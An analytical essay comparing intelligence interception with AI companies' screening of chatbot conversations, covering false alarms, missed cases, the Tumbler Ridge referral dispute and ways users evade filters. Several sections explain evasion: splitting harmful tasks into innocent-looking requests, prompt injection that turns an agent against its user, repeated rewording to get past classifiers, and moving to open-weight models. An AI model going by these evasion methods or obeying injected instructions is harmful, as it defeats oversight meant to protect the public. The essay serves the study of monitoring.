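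Even with such records, a case the police close isn't necessarily a false alarm. They may believe the image is criminal but be unable to find out who uploaded it. The error rate for images also wouldn't apply to threats of violence, because an image either is or isn't criminal when the police receive it, whereas a threat is about something that may never happen.

### What a mistake costs

In the least harmful kind of false alarm, a stranger reads an innocent message and discards it. The purchasing clerk who wrote to the chemicals dealer loses some privacy, but no money, freedom or reputation. Losing privacy is still a harm, especially if the message was about an illness or an affair, and millions of people could suffer it without anyone complaining.

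German law makes complaints about false alarms particularly unlikely. The BND must tell people afterwards that it captured their communications, unless telling them would endanger the purpose of the surveillance or the national interest. It also doesn't have to tell them if it deleted the personal data immediately, as it should with an irrelevant match. In 2022, the independent commission that approves the searches considered 16 people for notification. According to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium, four were to be told, ten were not to be told for the time being, and it was impossible to notify the other two.

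The German government maintains that the courts' control of surveillance is only postponed, because people can sue once they have been told, and that the commission provides equivalent protection until then. But people whose messages the BND deletes immediately are never told, so for them the postponement is permanent. There is a good reason for this exception, because the BND would have to identify the sender of every irrelevant message to notify them all, which would probably intrude on them more than the original search did.

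The commission received nine complaints from members of the public in 2010 and found no violation of rights in any of them, according to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in six months of 2026. The numbers probably differ mainly because people notice when they are banned but not when someone else reads their e-mail.

A student who loses an account can use another chatbot the same afternoon, but a programmer may lose months of work and a small company may be unable to serve its customers. A successful appeal restores access, but the company may not recover a contract it lost in the meantime.

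A mistaken report to the police can do much more damage. Officers may question someone in front of their family, search their home or take their computer, and the company can't undo a search by withdrawing its report later. If the officers expect an armed person, the visit itself may be dangerous.

These differences determine how sure a company should be before each step. Suppose p is the probability that a person is dangerous, H is the harm of acting against an innocent person and M is the harm of failing to act against a dangerous one. Acting causes an expected harm of (1 − p)H, and not acting causes an expected harm of pM. It is better to act when

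p > H / (H + M)

If M is 1,000 times as bad as a reviewer reading an innocent conversation, the reviewer should read anything with a probability above about 0.1%. The example's one in 118, or about 0.8%, is well above that. If M is only nine times as bad as a mistaken police visit, the company should call the police only when the probability is above 10%, so one in 118 is far too low. The same precision can therefore be high enough to justify human review but much too low to justify calling the police.

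The formula is only a guide, since nobody can reliably estimate H and M. It also leaves out the effect on other users. If they believe a dark joke could bring the police to their door, some will stop talking to the chatbot about violent thoughts, including people the conversation might have helped.

### Missed cases

Neither intelligence agencies nor AI companies have a good way to count what their filters miss. Reading a random sample of unflagged conversations would rarely find a dangerous one, because so few of them are dangerous. In the example with a billion conversations, the two filters miss 145 dangerous ones, about one in 6.9 million of those that never reach a reviewer. Reading 100,000 unflagged conversations would take as much work as a full day of normal reviewing and would have about a 1.4% chance of finding even one of the 145.

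Finding no dangerous conversations in the sample would prove very little. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of n items contains no cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. For a sample of 100,000, this is three in 100,000, or about 30,000 missed conversations in a day. The company would have read 100,000 private conversations and still be unable to tell whether its filters had missed 145 dangerous ones or about 30,000.

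A provider could find more missed cases by sampling mainly from conversations that scored just below the threshold, where such cases are probably more common. But this wouldn't find a dangerous conversation that the filter scored as completely harmless, and a disguised request may get such a score.

Companies can also test a filter on dangerous conversations they already hold, as OpenAI did with its GPT-5.6 monitor. This reliably shows whether the filter recognises those examples, some of which may be very hard, but not how it would handle a method that nobody at the company has thought of.

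A third approach compares two independent ways of finding cases. Suppose a classifier finds 80 dangerous users in a month and tips from outside the company identify 50, including 40 that the classifier also found. The classifier found 40 of the 50 users in the tips, so its recall appears to be 80%. If it found 80% of all dangerous users, there were about 100 in total, and both methods missed about 10. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

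The estimate is too optimistic if both methods tend to find the same people. A user who makes open threats will probably trigger the classifier and alarm an acquaintance, while one who plans quietly may do neither. Some missed cases become known only after an attack, when investigators read the attacker's old conversations. These cases can reveal a serious mistake, but recall can't be calculated from them, because nobody knows how many dangerous people the filter missed who never carried out an attack.

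Agencies have fewer ways than AI companies to find what their screening missed. The BND deletes unmatched traffic at once, so its staff can't go back and check it. Keeping the traffic for this purpose would mean storing, and sometimes reading, the messages of people who had just been cleared. An AI company that keeps its inference log for some time can run a new classifier on old conversations to find what the previous one missed, though this intrudes on privacy in a similar way.

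Without a measure of missed cases, it's impossible to know whether the BND's search improved between 2010 and 2022. If the BND removed only spam and useless search terms, it avoided flagging millions of communications and lost almost nothing. If it also removed terms that would have matched a few real plots, part of the drop in matches came from missing those plots, which none of the published figures show.

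## Can people avoid the screen by rewording a request or moving elsewhere?

Some of the people a filter misses are trying to avoid it, and may change their wording, split a request into parts or move to a service that nobody screens. Rewording works much better between two people who share a code than in a request to an AI model, because the request still has to tell the model what to do.

### Word lists and meaning

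A word list can only find the words on it. If an agency lists "sarin", its computers flag a message that contains that word and ignore one that uses a chemical name, a nickname or the Arabic word. The agency can add more entries, but covering a substance with ten common names in each of 20 languages takes 200 entries, and each one flags more innocent messages.

A list of search words cannot cover a private code. If the purchasing clerk and the chemicals dealer have agreed to call the drums "birthday presents", nothing in the clerk's e-mail looks unusual. The agency would still collect the e-mail because it searches for the dealer's address. To avoid that search, the dealer would need a new address.

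A classifier handles rewording better than a keyword list because it works from a language model's activations, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings, even if the texts share no words. Suppose a hotel chain wants to find complaints about noise. A list containing "noise" and "loud" would miss a guest who wrote that the wedding party upstairs went on until four, and would flag one who liked the loud wallpaper. A classifier trained on a few thousand labelled reviews would probably get both right. But classifiers tend to do worse in languages that were rare in their training data.

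A classifier can still fail on text unlike its training examples, and a persistent attacker can look for such text. Kramár and colleagues, who built the probes for Google's Gemini, write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the filter, and they cite research suggesting that doing so may be impossible. Classifiers therefore stop casual rewording much more reliably than they stop someone who keeps experimenting.

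### Requests that each look innocent

A person can also split a harmful request into messages that each seem harmless. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers divided the work into small tasks that seemed innocent and left out the context that would have revealed their purpose. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

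Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the attackers' work, and at the peak their system sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Splitting up a large project takes many more messages than asking for everything at once, which gives the provider more to find. Anthropic still found this activity too late to prevent every break-in.

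Reading the whole conversation helps detect a request that a user has split into parts, as does linking accounts when the user has spread the parts among several. But innocent people also ask questions that look suspicious together. Someone who asks about door locks, burglar alarms and the dates of a neighbour's holiday may be planning a burglary or looking after the neighbour's house.

### The Oxford benchmark

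In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi of the University of Oxford published *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, which tests how well monitors handle split requests. They assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work and tried 17 monitor configurations on them. Most of the monitors were language models that gave each message they checked a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful task into three to 13 requests, usually about seven. In half of these, the researchers mixed in unrelated harmless requests. Other transcripts contain an injected instruction, which an attacker plants in an e-mail or other material the agent reads, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of the user.

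The main measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1.

These are the results for four of the monitors, all running on Google's Gemma 4 model. The last column gives the share of harmful split requests that the monitor first flagged at the right time.

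| What the monitor read and judged | AUC, split requests | AUC, injected instructions | Well-timed first flags, split requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, for its action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for its content | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% |
| Selected quotations from the conversation | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% |

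Monitors that judged content did slightly better than those that judged actions on split requests, but were close to guessing on injected instructions. Pramod and colleagues attribute this to monitors specialising in one kind of threat, but the test's design probably also explains much of the difference. The injected instruction appears in both the harmful transcripts and the innocent ones, where the agent refused to follow it, so a monitor that looks for harmful text will find it in both. It may have detected every attack but been unable to tell which ones succeeded.

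The user is the victim of an injected instruction, so a provider that banned accounts based on harmful text alone could ban someone merely for receiving a malicious e-mail.

### Ten per cent is too many false alarms

Pramod and colleagues allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of innocent transcripts. At that rate, the monitor that judged the agent's actions across the whole conversation caught 94% of the split requests. In the earlier example of a billion conversations a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous, it would flag about 940 of the dangerous ones and 100 million innocent ones, so about one flag in 106,000 would be correct. Reading all the flagged conversations would take more than a million people working eight hours a day.

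A first stage that uses little compute, such as Anthropic's probe, can pass on a similar share because another automated system checks what it flags. But these monitors call a language model for every message they check, so they would use a lot of compute as a first stage.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee good results at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 5% of innocent conversations score higher than every dangerous one, and the other 95% score lower. The AUC is 0.95, but a company that can tolerate flagging only 1% of innocent conversations would catch none of the dangerous ones. Suppose instead that 95% of dangerous conversations score higher than every innocent one, and the other 5% score lower than every innocent one. The AUC is still 0.95, but the company could catch 95% of the dangerous conversations with no false alarms. A company needs to know the recall at the false-positive rate it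 can tolerate, which the AUC alone doesn't provide.

### When does a split request become harmful?

The monitors were bad at locating the harm. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the overall task, typically a span of ten messages. The best monitor's first flag was well timed in only half of the harmful split requests. That result is optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same transcripts on which they scored the monitors. When they chose the thresholds on separate transcripts, Gemma's scores fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

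Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. Allowing a margin of four messages raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points, so some of the errors were small. An AI model had labeled the message where the harm began, and those labels were uncertain too. In a check of 40 transcripts, two different models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

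An early flag can help a reviewer stop a hacker before the attack. But innocent programmers take many of the same preparatory steps, so a monitor that relies on those steps will probably cause many false alarms in real traffic. An early flag also leaves the reviewer with less evidence for a ban.

The researchers also tested conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. Pramod and colleagues count such flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider looking for dangerous users might still want to see some of these conversations, since the user did request something harmful.

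Real evasion is probably harder to detect than the benchmark suggests. An AI model wrote the agents' messages and simulated the results of their actions. Each split request also stays within one conversation, while a real user could continue in another conversation or with another company. The researchers caution that the AUCs are not evidence that the monitors are ready for real traffic, and that good results don't show whether the monitors can withstand a deliberate adversary.

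### What the target finds out

People whose messages are intercepted usually get no sign that a filter has flagged them. The clerk's e-mail reaches the dealer whether or not an agency has copied it, so the clerk can't tell whether writing "birthday presents" avoided detection. People can learn about an agency's methods from leaks and trials and take general precautions, but they can't test whether those precautions work.

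A chatbot user can see refusals, interrupted answers and bans. Anthropic has also described "fallbacks" in Claude Fable 5, where the system switches to a less capable model after a biology question. Each response gives the user some information about what triggers the filter.

Suppose a filter catches 95% of a user's attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. After n attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

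1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each reworded request independently has a 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40% after ten attempts and 92% after 50. A persistent user can therefore get past a filter that stops nearly all individual requests.

But the provider also learns from the attempts. In this example, an average of 19 flagged attempts come before the first success. If the provider bans an account at its third flag, the user has only about a 14% chance of getting a request through first, and would need about seven accounts on average. Getting through would be harder still if the provider linked those accounts. Real users improve with practice, so their odds may be better than this, although a request that gets past the filter may still produce a useless answer.

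A provider can't easily keep its filter as secret as an agency does, because refusing a dangerous request shows the user that it was detected. It can keep an investigation secret, for example by refusing a request without mentioning that the account is under review. It could also delay a ban until it has found the user's other accounts, but this risks further misuse in the meantime.

People also adapt to what they read about detection. OpenAI found that a scam network had asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, or had removed them by hand, after months of online discussion about dashes as a sign of AI writing. In 2026 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit reports on running fake social media accounts. The reports discussed backup accounts and ways to keep Facebook from detecting coordination, but the operators apparently gave much less thought to OpenAI's investigators,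 who could read the reports.

### How much a request has to reveal

The clerk's code works because the dealer knows what it means. A user who wanted a chatbot's help with the "birthday presents" would have to explain the term, and the explanation would be in the inference log. A request must contain enough information for the model to help, and a classifier based on a similar model can usually interpret it too. This limits how far a user can disguise a request to a chatbot, whereas two people can agree on a code through a channel that no one records.

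A US government test partly supports this argument. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined a Chinese model that anyone can download. The testers sent it 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, then repeated them with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The model still refused most of the requests, and even the most effective jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers. The test covered only one model and a small set of requests, and a private jailbreak might work better than a public one.

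The same assessment shows how the argument can fail. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits with no stated malicious purpose. To do the work, the model had to be told what the task was, but not why anyone wanted it done. Splitting a request takes advantage of the same gap, because the user can describe each part fully without mentioning the aim.

Disguising a request is therefore hardest when the information is dangerous whatever the purpose, as with instructions for making a nerve agent. It is much easier with programming or translation, where a criminal's request may be identical to an ordinary customer's.

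Splitting a request does not always hide its purpose, though. In the Oxford benchmark, the monitor that read only the agent's latest message still caught 78% of the split requests at the 10% false-positive limit. Most of these conversations evidently contained at least one message that looked suspicious by itself. Misuse may be easier to detect in agents, since an agent that sends e-mails and logs in to accounts reveals more than a chatbot that only answers questions. However, nobody designed the requests to defeat these monitors, and a real attacker might.

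Splitting a task also takes skill, because the user has to know which parts to ask for and how to put them together. According to OpenAI, the Russian-speaking hacker who asked ChatGPT for components made many requests that required deep knowledge of Windows. The group that misused Claude Code built its own system to run the attacks. A beginner who needs the model to explain the whole task is much less able to split it, so screening is likely to be more effective against amateurs than professionals. This advantage will shrink as unscreened models get better at planning.

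### Leaving the monitored channel

A suspect can avoid content searches by switching from e-mail to end-to-end encrypted messaging, although some metadata may remain visible. The suspect's correspondents also have to switch, and one who keeps using e-mail can expose the others.

A chatbot user can instead download an open-weight model, one whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how it works) are public. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer sends nothing to the developer, so the developer has no text to screen or metadata to trace. The user can also switch alone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that developers can't universally apply monitoring, classifiers or bans once the weights are public. People with the weights can also often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful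 requests.

Encrypted messaging carries a message about as well as e-mail does, but people who move to an open-weight model lose some ability. How much they lose depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service.

The best open-weight models are now a few months behind the best closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May that the gap had averaged four months since January.

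Other methods give larger gaps. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be a better guide to its real ability. All these estimates leave out closed models that companies have built but not released.

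For screening, the gap in dangerous abilities matters more than the gap in general ability. On cyberattacks, AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a newer version of the model CAISI tested. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

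An open-weight model can be months behind the best closed models and still be dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per release. A criminal who needs only this ability doesn't need a better closed model. Screening the newest closed models may still delay, by several months, crimes that require abilities only those models have, which gives defenders time to fix weaknesses.

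Moving to an open-weight model can also save money. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack cost roughly $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so many users would have to rent computing power. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI systems within a year.

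### Who actually moves?

In October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. According to OpenAI, the user's reports described a wider programme of influence operations that ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on local computers.

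The refusal does not seem to have stopped the campaign, but OpenAI got evidence about it when the user returned. OpenAI found related memes and videos online, few of which attracted any attention. The user could have edited the report with one of the local models and revealed nothing to OpenAI.

Others stay with the monitored provider. The two Chinese clusters that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 used ChatGPT to write posts criticising American technology policy, even though China's wider strategy emphasises local models. OpenAI says it can't determine why. The operators may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient, or not expected anyone to notice them.

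Some people move between closed models instead. Because Anthropic had published a detailed account of an influence operation it disrupted in 2025, OpenAI was able to link it to the actor behind one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. When companies share such information, moving between screened services becomes less useful, but sharing doesn't help with a model that runs on the user's own computer.

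When dangerous users leave, screening also becomes less efficient for the company they left. Suppose half of the dangerous conversations in the earlier example move to open-weight models and the innocent ones stay. About one in 235 of the conversations that reach reviewers is then dangerous, down from one in 118. Reviewers still have almost as much to read, and the dangerous users they find are probably the less careful ones.

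## When does a flagged conversation reach the police?

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated screening flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Employees reviewed the account and OpenAI banned it, but the company did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself.

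The filter flagged the attacker about eight months before the attack, and the dispute is over how people at OpenAI handled the flag.

### What OpenAI knew and decided

The firmest evidence about June 2025 is a letter that OpenAI's vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). The automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI concluded that she had broken the rules, but that there was no "credible and imminent planning". After her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second account and told the police about it.

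The reviewers' recommendations are less certain. According to a February press report copied in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's leaders decided against contacting the authorities. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting by the law firm Edelson, adds that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the Canadian police. People suing OpenAI allege that two of the reviewers considered the user a credible threat and recommended calling the police, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*.

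British Columbia, which is also suing, alleges that the company's leaders did not act on the recommendation. Its complaint draws on whistleblowers and the *Journal*'s reporting, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), so the lawsuit is not fully independent of the press reports.

OpenAI replies that the case did not meet its threshold for a referral. This and the allegation could both be true. The reviewers may have thought the user was likely to hurt someone eventually, while the rule required a sign that she would do it soon. The attack came months later, so there may have been no such sign in June. In that case OpenAI followed its rule, but the rule was unsuited to someone who would take months to act.

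### The lawsuits

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a federal court in California on 21 September 2026. They want OpenAI to pay for the emergency response, health care and a replacement school, and the court to order changes in how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Families had filed seven suits in April and another 30 on 2 September, according to Sharma's *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed the September suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). By November there were 41 suits.

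The claim about the police relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A patient had told a university psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted rather like a therapist for some users, including the shooter.

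OpenAI asked the court on 18 November to dismiss all the suits. It argues that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the constitutional right to free speech protects chatbot conversations as it does books and video games. The free speech argument seems to apply more to what ChatGPT wrote than to the decision not to call the police, which employees made after reading the conversations. Those employees arguably resemble a therapist more than the chatbot does, although they had never met the user and may not have known whom she might attack.

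*Tarasoff* also shows that a warning may achieve little. The therapist told the campus police, who questioned the patient and let him go. Even if OpenAI had a duty to report the shooter, the plaintiffs would probably still have to persuade a jury that a report in June 2025 would have changed what happened the following February. Sharma notes that no court has yet applied this duty to an AI company and that the province's factual claims are untested.

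The shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, except those about weapons and explosives, are due to become public on 8 December. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had opposed it. The company had also refused to share the conversations with the province, according to Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

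The logs should help show what the reviewers could have seen, if readers separate the first account from the second. But anyone who already knows about the shooting will find it hard to judge how alarming the conversations looked beforehand. A fairer test would be to mix them with conversations from other accounts that OpenAI flagged that month and ask experienced reviewers which users they would report, without telling them what any of the users did later.

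The logs also matter to a separate claim about how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. OpenAI could be at fault for those responses even if its decision about the police was reasonable, or the other way round.

### How the referral rule changed

Under OpenAI's published policy in 2025, human reviewers examined threats to other people and might contact the police if they found an imminent one (CADE Project, *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*). After the shooting, a spokeswoman described the threshold as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

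OpenAI has kept most of that wording but changed the evidence it expects. It set out its current criteria for users in April 2026, but O'Leary had already described them in the February letter and dated the work with outside experts to "several months" earlier. So OpenAI seems to have begun revising its criteria before the shooting.

| | June 2025 | Described in February and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
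| Risk that justifies a referral | Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Target, means and timing of an attack | Reviewers apparently gave weight to whether the user had discussed them | The user does not have to discuss them |
| What happens to the shooter's first account | A ban | A ban and a referral, according to OpenAI |

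Suppose a user spends several weeks praising people who have attacked schools, and writes that everyone in town will soon know his name. He never mentions a particular school, a weapon or a date. A reviewer in 2025 might only have banned him, because he had described no plan. Under the newer criteria, a reviewer can treat the pattern of messages as a reason to call the police.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the shooter's first account if it discovered the account today. This is a significant admission about the old criteria, but only weak evidence that the new ones work, because OpenAI already knew how the case had ended. OpenAI also didn't say how many harmless users it would report under the new criteria. In April, Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* notes that OpenAI publicly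 explained its criteria within days of the apology, but didn't mention Tumbler Ridge or any other specific act of violence.

### What the referral numbers reveal

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week worldwide. The company hasn't published a figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria have led to more referrals. In the first half of the year, it sent child abuse reports at roughly 300 times this rate, but those reports don't require anyone to predict what a user will do.

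OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories as support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, which Rijo summarises, Brazilian police arrested a 36-year-old farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody, and a court order now keeps him away from his son.

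If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The farmer denies guilt through his lawyer, who argues that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is reasonable, because a violent sentence can mean something different if the chatbot had just proposed a crime story. The case can't be one of the 200. The farmer left custody on 13 August, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter began.

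OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country. The most useful figures would be how often the police found signs of a real plan and how many cases OpenAI's investigators considered but did not report. A company that published only the first figure could improve its apparent success rate by reporting only the most obvious cases.

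### Canada's response

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting, and the company agreed to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, keep revising its referral criteria with the government and outside experts, and get better at detecting banned users who return. It also promised to periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

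These commitments are voluntary, and British Columbia wants more. In September Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, proposed changes to Canada's Criminal Code that would make people accountable for what AI systems do. She also said the case showed an urgent need for strong national safeguards, according to *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting* (Omid, 2026). In neither statement did she specify when a company should have to call the police, the point on which OpenAI and its alleged dissenters disagreed.

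British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating a different question, whether ChatGPT used personal information appropriately, including whether its responses could influence behaviour. In September, the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

### Should companies report more people?

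The main argument for reporting more people is that the police can find out things a company can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has already threatened a neighbour. An officer may be able to check both from the station. If the company waits until the conversation alone proves that an attack is near, it leaves the decision to its own staff, who know less about the user's life offline than the police could find out.

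A ban stops the user from getting help through that account, but it can also make matters worse, because the company can no longer see what the user does. If the company hasn't told the police, possibly nobody who knows about the threat is still watching.

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, argues for a law requiring companies to report serious online threats. It concedes that such a law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it may be unclear that harm is imminent. Under a duty to report imminent threats, OpenAI would have had to make much the same judgement in June 2025. To change the result, the law would have to cover serious threats that are not obviously imminent, which are also the hardest to distinguish from anger or fantasy.

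Opponents worry that the police would receive too many reports to investigate properly. This is not a serious problem at the present rate, because even ten times as many referrals would amount to only about 22 a day worldwide. But a much looser rule for referrals could make it one. If OpenAI reported one in every 100,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users, the police would get 12,000 reports a week, and at ten hours per report, investigating them would take 3,000 officers working full time.

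The FBI had a similar problem with President Bush's surveillance programme, when it had to follow up every lead although few were useful. Reports that explain how urgent a case is, and why, would let the police deal with the most worrying cases first.

A police visit can also endanger the person reported, especially if it startles someone in a crisis. *Closing the Reporting Gap* acknowledges this risk, which OpenAI has also raised, and recommends that experts screen the material before anyone calls the police. Screening would reduce needless visits, but the remaining visits could still be dangerous.

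People who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. This effect is hard to measure because people who keep quiet leave no record. It probably depends more on what users have heard about referrals than on the threshold for making them, so one widely reported mistake could deter more people than a change in the threshold.

Most of these objections apply more strongly to sending officers to someone's door than to asking a specialist to look at a case. A company could therefore use a lower threshold for a report marked as non-urgent than for an emergency call. But the company can't control what the police do with the report. Some forces have staff trained to assess threats, while others may simply make an arrest. In some countries, a report could expose the user to abuse. A company that operates worldwide may need to consider who will receive a report as well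 as what the user wrote.

### Why self-harm is different

In 2025 OpenAI chose not to refer users to the police for suicidal statements, citing users' privacy. ChatGPT instead directs them to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. A threat to someone else justifies more intrusion because the potential victim has no part in the conversation and can't seek help or leave. A suicidal user can still accept help, and may be more willing to talk if talking doesn't bring the police.

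The number of people involved is also much larger. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 1.2 million people a week had conversations that suggested they were considering suicide, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). If the company called the police about one in 1,000 of them, it would make 1,200 calls a week, about 80 times its recent rate of referrals for violence. Many of those calls would probably bring armed officers to people who needed a nurse or a relative.

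OpenAI makes an exception for teenagers whose parents have linked accounts with them. If its systems and reviewers detect signs of serious self-harm, OpenAI may notify the parents, sharing only what parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. In April 2026 it also announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to receive notifications. These measures involve someone who knows the user, which is often an advantage over involving the police, but not if a notified relative is contributing to the user's distress.

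Self-harm and harm to others are not always easy to separate. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed herself after killing eight other people. Futurism describes a man who came to believe that his mother was poisoning him, confided in ChatGPT as a "best friend", and killed her and then himself. A system that treats a despairing user only as a suicide risk could miss the danger to the people around them. Reviewers therefore need to check for threats to others in conversations that a classifier has labelled as self-harm, which is difficult because there are so many of them.

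### What an analyst can do with a match

An intelligence analyst also decides whether a match matters and who should hear about it, but agencies usually treat these as separate decisions. If the purchasing clerk's e-mail seems to concern a weapons programme, the analyst writes a report for officials who deal with weapons. Giving the clerk's details to the police has its own legal conditions. German law, for example, allows the BND to pass intercepted personal data to the police only for certain serious dangers and crimes, so an analyst who noticed that the clerk was padding his expenses could not tell the police.

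The two steps are closer together in the United States, where the FBI is both a police force and an intelligence agency. In the 2023 infrastructure case, the FBI both ran the searches and disrupted the possible attack, so no outside company had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to pass on.

American intelligence agencies also have a formal duty to warn. Under Intelligence Community Directive 191, from 2015, an agency that obtains credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or those responsible for protecting them. The agency can waive this duty, for instance if a warning would endanger a source. This threshold is closer to OpenAI's old approach than to its new one, because a vague threat against an unnamed school would probably not count as specific. But the directive sets only a minimum, and an agency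 may share weaker information through its ordinary reports.

The agencies' greatest advantage is that they can keep watching when they are unsure. If the analyst can't tell whether the clerk is dangerous, she can ask for his address to be added to the list of selectors and read what he writes next month. An AI provider that leaves a suspicious account open to learn more risks helping the user prepare an attack. OpenAI tries to revoke access as soon as it finds a serious violation. This makes sense for a product that could give dangerous advice, but it means reviewers often have to decide whether to contact the police using only what they have already seen.

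### The second account

OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who opened new accounts, but it did not identify the shooter's second account before the attack. O'Leary's letter confirms this failure but does not explain it. British Columbia alleges that the company deactivated the first account without permanently blocking the shooter.

Better screening might have changed this part of the case. If OpenAI had connected the two accounts, reviewers could have compared the new conversations with the old ones and looked for signs that the danger was growing. They might also have assessed her under the more flexible criteria, depending on when OpenAI adopted them. A more accurate classifier would have made no difference in June 2025, because the existing one had already brought her to the reviewers' attention and someone at OpenAI still had to decide whether to call the police.

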